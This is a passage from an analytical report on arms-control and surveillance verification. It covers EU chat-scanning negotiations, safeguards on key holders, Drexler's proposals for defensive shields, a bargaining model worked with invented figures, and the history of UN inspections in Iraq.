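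The critics' argument applied to every scheme that searches a device before its messages are encrypted. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a 2021 paper in which cryptographers and security researchers argued that such scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a child-protection organisation, maintains that the technology for matching known images is effective, already in use and protective of privacy. These positions can both be true, because software that reveals nothing about innocent photos now could later be given a different list to match against.

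The European Union has been arguing about this since 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law on child sexual abuse that included scanning encrypted messages. As of early December 2026, no permanent law exists. According to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), EU countries adopted a temporary measure in July that lets messaging services scan voluntarily until 3 April 2028. It exempts apps such as Signal and WhatsApp that use end-to-end encryption, which means only the sender and recipient can read a message.

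Negotiators have provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law as well. They still disagree about what services may look for in other messages:

| Target | What the software has to do | Who would allow a voluntary search |
|---|---|---|
| Known abuse images | match a list | national governments; the Parliament for specific users only |
| New abuse images | judge an image that is on no list | most of the governments that have taken a position |
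| Grooming (adults approaching children for abuse) | interpret a conversation | at least nine governments |

These positions come from a German diplomatic cable of 18 November that *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* summarises. With each row down the table, the software has to exercise more judgement and examine more of what innocent people say. A service that checked a billion messages a day and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would produce 10,000 false alarms daily. Supporters of a wider search reply that a list cannot catch abuse that nobody has recorded yet. METR objects to fixed questions for a similar reason.

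Whom to search is also in dispute. Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, describes a conflict between letting services voluntarily scan all users and requiring them to scan suspects. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament insists on targeted monitoring with a judge's permission, while the Commission and the national governments disagree.

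The word "voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. A critic quoted in *EU Council Approves New "Chat Control" Mandate* (Tsai, 2025) argues that the governments' November 2025 position would reward or penalise services depending on whether they scanned. Breyer reported on 1 December 2026, in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026), that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists had urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. The next round of talks between the EU institutions is due on 8 December.

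In 2019, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an extreme version of such a search in a thought experiment about a world where one person could destroy civilisation. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for signs of weapon-making and sends suspicious ones to human officers. Privacy filters blur intimate body parts, and can hide faces and names until investigators need them. The filters would limit what the officers see, but the tags would still record everything, and whoever ran the system could use a software update to change what counted as suspicious.

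### Who can refuse a new question

Most of the safeguards designers have proposed against such changes depend on someone outside the government's control who can refuse or raise an alarm.

| Safeguard | What it does when an independent party takes part | What it does when one government controls all the key holders |
|---|---|---|
| Several key holders | lets them refuse a question that the parties have not approved | nothing |
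| Public log of approved questions | exposes a new question or a changed list | little, because the government can run questions outside the log |
| Limits on the number of questions | caps how much the answers can add up to | nothing, because the holders can raise the limit |
| Expiry dates | force the parties to agree again | little, because the holders can keep their keys |
| Inspection of the code by both sides | can expose hidden functions | little, because the government can run different code |

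With several key holders, the number needed to run a question matters as much as the total. In SecureDNA's example of five servers, any three can answer, so a government needs to control only three. If all five were required, any one holder could block a misuse, but also a legitimate search.

Key holders also have to be independent in practice. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* notes that Chinese law requires telecom and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and help with decryption. Splitting a key among five Chinese companies would therefore protect it against a thief but not against the Chinese government. If adding a question required both an American and a Chinese share, neither government could add one alone, though the two could still do so together.

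A log works best when the people affected can read it. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes letting users inspect each disclosure that a confidential AI service makes about them, because even a carefully limited output can reveal more than intended. Police and weapons inspectors would often want to delay this access, since a suspect who reads the log can destroy evidence. If the list is secret, the public log can contain only a cryptographic commitment to it, which shows that someone changed the list but not what they added, so an independent reviewer would have to see the addition.

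Expiry dates force supporters to win the argument again, but they do not settle it. In a post that Tsai quotes, Breyer reported in March 2026 that the European Parliament had rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote. By July, the EU had adopted the new temporary measure. A technical expiry date is stronger if the holders destroy their shares, but nobody can prove that no copy survives.

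Inspecting the code can confirm that a program compares items with a list but cannot reveal what a secret list contains. Inspection also protects only people who can verify that the machine is running the inspected program, and a government that controls the machines can stop them from checking.

Courts could also decide which searches are justified. A judge accepted by both governments could refuse requests that went beyond the treaty, protecting the host government from overeager inspectors. Such a judge would do much less to protect citizens whose own government wanted to use the same equipment against them.

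These safeguards are therefore better suited to verification between rivals than to domestic surveillance. Each rival has its own engineers, keeps its own share of the key and has a strong reason to object if the other changes the question. A citizen usually has none of these, so a tool built for treaties can become more dangerous when a government uses it on its own citizens.

A more durable restraint is to use an instrument that can answer only one kind of question. A bubble detector can compare warheads, but no government can make it read messages, whereas a phone scanner or a secure enclave can be reprogrammed for a new task overnight. A government that controlled every key holder could still build a different instrument, but it would have to pay for it and install it wherever it wanted to search. People would be more likely to notice this than a silent change to a list.

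## Whether strong shields and inspection can coexist

Governments admit inspectors because they see some advantage in doing so or some danger in refusing. Iraq let UN inspectors in after the 1991 Gulf War partly because refusal could have restarted the war. A shield would remove that danger, because it is a defence so strong that outsiders cannot destroy or seize what it protects without unacceptable losses. If AI and automated factories eventually make defence far stronger than attack, no one could force an inspection, and a government could run a weapons programme behind its shield.

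This would matter because real shields would probably be imperfect. If every country had a shield that stopped everything and always would, a hidden weapon could hurt no one outside the country that hid it. But real shields might stop missiles and not a virus that travellers carry across the border. Some countries might have no shield, so a neighbour that had one could threaten them. A new weapon might also defeat existing shields, and the search for that weapon would then be the programme most worth hiding. It could be a small research project with no stockpile for inspectors to find.

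### Drexler's order of events

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, thinks strong defences and inspection can support each other. His *Security without Dystopia* (2024) argues that more ways to limit what an inspector learns would allow more agreements, even between hostile states, and could help countries rely less on threats. One way is to withhold tactically useful information until it is out of date.

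Drexler (2025), in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, predicts the order in which the necessary technologies will arrive:

1. Provably secure software comes first, because AI is improving quickly at writing code and proving theorems.
2. Structured transparency follows, because it depends on trustworthy software.
3. Enormous productive capacity takes longer, because factories are harder to develop than software or sensors.
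4. Verifiably defensive forces on an overwhelming scale come last, because they need all of the above.

Fast progress could shorten the gaps between these steps, but Drexler expects the order to hold because each step depends on earlier ones.

The weak point is the word "verifiably," because a country that doesn't care whether others can check its shield needs the factories but not the transparency. Under this sequence, inspection tools could be ready before shields are, but governments might still build shields without using them first.

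Drexler (2024) also argues in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* that a defender can win without better technology if it has enough defences. Suppose an interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a missile. A country facing 100 missiles with 1,000 interceptors can fire ten at each, and on average about 0.1 missiles get through. If the attacker has secretly built another 900 missiles, the defender has one interceptor for each of the 1,000 missiles, and about 500 get through. This kind of shield works only while limits on missiles hold, so it increases the need for inspection.

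*Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) uses illustrative payoffs to show why rivals might choose mutual security over trying to win. Each side gets 95 for mutual security, 100 for achieving dominance and −100 for losing. On these figures, a government should gamble on dominance only if it is at least 97.5 per cent sure of winning. The result depends heavily on the small gap between 95 and 100, which Drexler justifies by expecting AI to make everyone much richer. Drexler concedes that the figures may undervalue the satisfaction of crushing an adversary. If a government valued dominance at 200, a 65 per cent chance of winning would be enough.

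### Proving that a shield is not also a weapon

Drexler calls the aim "constrained opacity," meaning limited concealment within an agreed verification system. A state could hide where its interceptors are and how they find their targets, but it would have to show that they cannot be used to attack. Some of this concealment would make war less likely, because an enemy that cannot see the gaps in a shield is less tempted to attack.

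The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that fear between states depends on whether defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Drexler expects AI to improve both conditions. The second looks harder to improve, because an interceptor that can hit a missile in space can often hit a satellite, and a robot army that can repel an invasion may be able to launch one.

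Even a purely defensive device can help an attacker. A country could strike first, destroy most of its enemy's missiles and rely on its shield to stop the few left. This was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. Inspectors would therefore have to assess a country's whole force, including its offensive missiles.

Some narrower claims look easier to check. For the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor for use at a missile factory. According to Coe and Vaynman, it would show whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Inspectors could use a similar sensor at an interceptor factory to check that each interceptor was too small to carry a warhead to another country.

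Location is more sensitive. Interceptors with a range of 100 kilometres cannot reach a neighbour if they stay 150 kilometres inside the border, but a map proving this would also show where the shield is thin. With existing cryptography, the host could commit to the position of each of its 1,000 launchers and prove in zero knowledge that every committed position is far enough from the border. The inspector could then pick 50 launchers at random to visit, and the host could move them afterwards. If 100 launchers were not where the host claimed, the inspector would have a better than 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only ten were misplaced, the chance would be about 40 per cent. The check would not detect launchers that the host never declared.

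Software-only limits are weaker because a host can change them overnight. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* proposes "objective technical benchmarks" that would test what a system can do without exposing how it works, but does not describe any.

The *defense favoured coordination design sketches* suggest one way to examine software and plans. Two parties would hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor would read all of one party's data, report its answers to both and then delete the data. The sketches say the most useful versions would need to be very reliable. In this case, the auditor would also have to judge what a whole army could do, which is much harder than checking one component.

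On new weapons, Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation* claims that advanced AI can thwart anything if it is "properly positioned," and gives the example of AI that monitors gene synthesis everywhere and blocks dangerous organisms. But this defence would require access behind other countries' shields, which their governments could refuse. Drexler acknowledges that intervention on this scale raises dystopian prospects.

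### What shields do to the bargain

Neither Drexler nor Coe and Vaynman apply the bargaining model to shields. This report extends the model to them in the calculation below, using invented figures, as in the earlier worked example.

Shields help an inspection deal. The host's own shield makes inspection less dangerous to it, because an air force that cannot reach its weapons plants has little use for a map of them. If the inspector's country also has a shield, the host gains less from arming in secret.

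But a shield also weakens punishment. A host caught cheating loses its share of the surplus the deal creates. If the deal's collapse no longer leads to war, that surplus is smaller, and the host has less to lose.

Suppose a shield makes what inspectors learn a quarter as useful for an attack and halves the surplus. Suppose also that a shield on the inspector's side halves what the host would gain from the weapon.

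| | Advantage leaked per unit of extra detection | Host's gain from the weapon | Surplus | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating | Highest that is safe for the host | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shields | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.36 | no deal |
| Only the host has a shield | 0.25 | 3 | 0.25 | above 1 | 0.12 | no deal |
| Both have shields | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.72 | a deal is possible |
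| Both have shields, and the deal includes trade worth 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.00 | a deal is possible |

When only the host has a shield, even certain detection does not deter it, because it still gains a great deal from arming and the inspector can do little in response. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal is always possible if inspection leaks nothing of military value, even when the response to cheating would be slow and ineffective. Their result holds here too, but only narrowly. With no leakage, a host with the only shield would accept a deal, but inspectors would need a 98 per cent chance of catching it cheating in each period.

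When both sides have shields, a wide range of inspections can work, but this still depends on the deal's collapse being harmful. If the surplus fell below about 0.19, the deal would fail again. Trade that ends when the deal ends can replace some of the lost threat of force. In the table's last row, trade makes the deal valuable enough that the spies and satellites from the earlier example would suffice without inspectors.

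The inspector's government could also say that it will respond to cheating by arming. *Coercive Cooperation* borrows a distinction from the economist Thomas Schelling between a threat, which commits a government to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out, and a warning, which states what it will do in its own interest anyway. "If you expel our inspectors, we will build more interceptors" is easy to believe because it is a warning.

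A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva adds that inspectors close off the cheapest places to build weapons, so a smaller reward is enough to persuade the host to comply. But the host can use those places again if it expels the inspectors, and a shield makes expelling them safer.

These results all depend on the size of effects that nobody can yet measure. I trust the direction of each effect more than the totals, and the most useful result is probably the contrast between one shield and two.

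### What Iraq feared

A host also fears things that no missile shield would stop. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and longer-range missiles, and linked the lifting of sanctions to Iraq's cooperation with inspectors. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) examines how Iraq responded. Its chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, draws on recordings Saddam Hussein made of meetings with his advisers.

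Iraq secretly destroyed its banned stocks in 1991, along with records that could have proved the destruction. For years it admitted only what it thought inspectors already knew. In August 1991 Saddam complained to advisers, "I have given them everything," and said Iraq had received nothing in return.

In 1995 Hussein Kamil, who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq assumed he would reveal everything, so it released boxes of documents it had hidden, which its agents had planted on his chicken farm. The CIA later judged this a genuine attempt to come clean, but at the time the new material convinced Western governments that Iraq was very good at deception and made them more suspicious.

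The inspectors next investigated how Iraq had hidden its programmes, which led them to Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Organization, the agency that both hid weapons secrets and protected Saddam's life. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that nearly all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved such places. Iraq had some reason to be suspicious, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters.

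In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for 70 hours after the chief UN inspector reported that it was not cooperating fully. Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq* lists palaces, security forces and the Republican Guard among the targets, and notes that suspected chemical and biological production plants were not among them. The U.S. Air Force's *1998*, a short history of the operation, does list weapons industry as one of seven target categories. Neither account shows that inspectors' records were used to choose targets, but the strikes hit institutions that inspectors had been trying to enter.

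| What Iraq feared | Grounds for the fear | Would narrow verification have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visits would help plotters kill or overthrow Saddam | spies had joined inspection teams | largely at the palaces, where instruments could have looked only for weapons; less so at the security agency, whose files were evidence |
| A list of weapons sites would serve as a target list | the United States had bombed Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 | partly: a commitment could have hidden the list for a time, but inspectors would still have had to visit the sites |
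| Admitting past work would bring more punishment | the admissions of 1995 increased suspicion | no: the past work was part of what inspectors had to check |
| Sanctions would continue whatever Iraq did | American officials said so | no |

The last fear mattered most in Pauly's account. In March 1997 US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. The following year Congress made overthrowing Saddam official American policy. Saddam told advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors."

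Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) explains that a government making a threat must also assure its target that the threat will end if the target complies. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) describes a similar trap in Iraq, where further revelations made relief from sanctions unlikely and continued denial prevented it. Pauly notes that Braut-Hegghammer gives more weight to confusion inside the Iraqi government, where officials feared making disclosures that might anger Saddam.

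Coe and Vaynman argue that without the security risk, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and the 2003 war would have been avoided. Pauly's evidence makes me doubt that. Instruments that revealed only weapons activity would have kept details of Saddam's bodyguards and sleeping quarters secret, but they could not have made Washington lift the sanctions.

A shield would have protected Iraq from the missiles of 1998 but not from a coup. It would also have removed the threats that persuaded Iraq to admit inspectors after the Gulf War and to readmit them in November 1998. But bombing Iraq a month later ended the inspections for four years.

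Inspections under pressure achieved a good deal in Iraq. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Iraq* records the view that inspectors eliminated most of the country's banned capabilities even without its full cooperation. In a Carnegie report, Mathews, Boyd and Ekeus proposed going further with "coercive inspections" backed by military forces. That option would not exist against a country with a strong shield.

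### A clean certificate for a tyranny

If inspectors report only that a country has no banned weapons, they do not disclose anything else they may have found, including prisons, torture and plans for a massacre. A tyrant could then use their report as proof of good behaviour.

Critics made a version of this argument about Iraq. The Washington Institute carried a *New Republic* article arguing that the core problem was the nature of the regime, which neither inspections nor sanctions addressed. In the Heritage Foundation's *The Anatomy of Clinton's Failure in Iraq*, the former diplomat Charles Lichenstein warned that a softened inspection deal would let Saddam "declare victory," and that other governments would then want to approve the results and lift sanctions.

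The reply is that governments can consent to inspections only if they are narrow. A government that expects inspectors to document its prisons will keep them out, and the world will learn nothing about its prisons or its weapons. The Arms Control Association conceded that inspecting and containing Iraq would not change its regime and might provide less certainty than occupying Baghdad, but argued that it would avoid the costs and uncertainties of an occupation.

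I find the reply convincing for weapons that could kill millions of people in other countries. A certificate does not stop journalists, refugees or satellites from revealing a government's other crimes. The objection is stronger when the certificate earns a reward that goes beyond weapons. For example, if a clean inspection ended every sanction, it would also lift those that other governments had imposed for repression.

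Governments can reduce this problem by linking each penalty to one demand. In 1998 the UN and American sanctions on Libya became tied to separate demands, one over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie and the other over banned weapons. This let Libya concede one issue at a time, and it gave up its weapons programmes in 2003. Eight years later a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, which probably made other dictators less willing to accept such a deal.

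Shields make the choice harder. A shielded host has less reason to fear attack if it cheats, so the deal has to offer more trade to keep it honest, and a tyrant would receive that trade too. A shield would also protect the tyrant from foreign intervention during a massacre, so helping such a government build one in exchange for inspections would be much harder to justify than giving it a certificate.

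### Before the shields go up, or after

An agreement made before countries build shields has practical advantages. Inspectors can install sensors in interceptor factories as they open and count production from the first unit. Governments can still put pressure on a country that refuses. But inspection is also most dangerous for the host before it has a shield, because an enemy can still bomb whatever the inspectors find.

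If governments wait until the shields are finished to start inspections, the host has less to fear from inspectors but also less reason to admit them. By then it may have spent years building weapons without any checks, and inspectors would have to reconstruct that history from records the host controls. They could no longer count on a threat of force to open a closed site.

Drexler favours what *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* calls a pivot "late in the game, but before a crisis." Governments would keep competing for now but prepare detailed plans for verification and defence, then switch when the risks of the race became obvious. The switch could take years, or perhaps only months. This approach is politically realistic because no government would have to disarm today, but it is risky because a country that finished its shield early could lose interest in the agreement before the switch.

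The table above suggests agreeing early and opening up in stages. Before either side has a shield, a host could commit to records of its missiles, bomb material and interceptors without revealing them. It would then open those records, and the sites they describe, as its shield made this safer. Neither country would deploy its next batch of interceptors until inspectors had confirmed the other's previous batch. This would avoid the worst case, in which only one country has a shield.

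Keeping two shields equally strong would be difficult. A large country needs more interceptors than a small one, a country with several enemies needs more than a country with one, and whichever side is ahead loses the most by waiting. Inspectors would also need to check the commitments against physical evidence while it still existed. But a host that falsified its records would have to settle on the lie early and keep it consistent for years.

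If the agreement fails, deterrence might still prevent war. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler concedes that verification "may not be strictly necessary," since deterrence has kept great powers from using nuclear weapons against each other, but he calls deterrence fragile. Shields could make it more fragile, because a government that can neither see nor threaten what is behind its rival's shield has a strong reason to look for a weapon that gets through.
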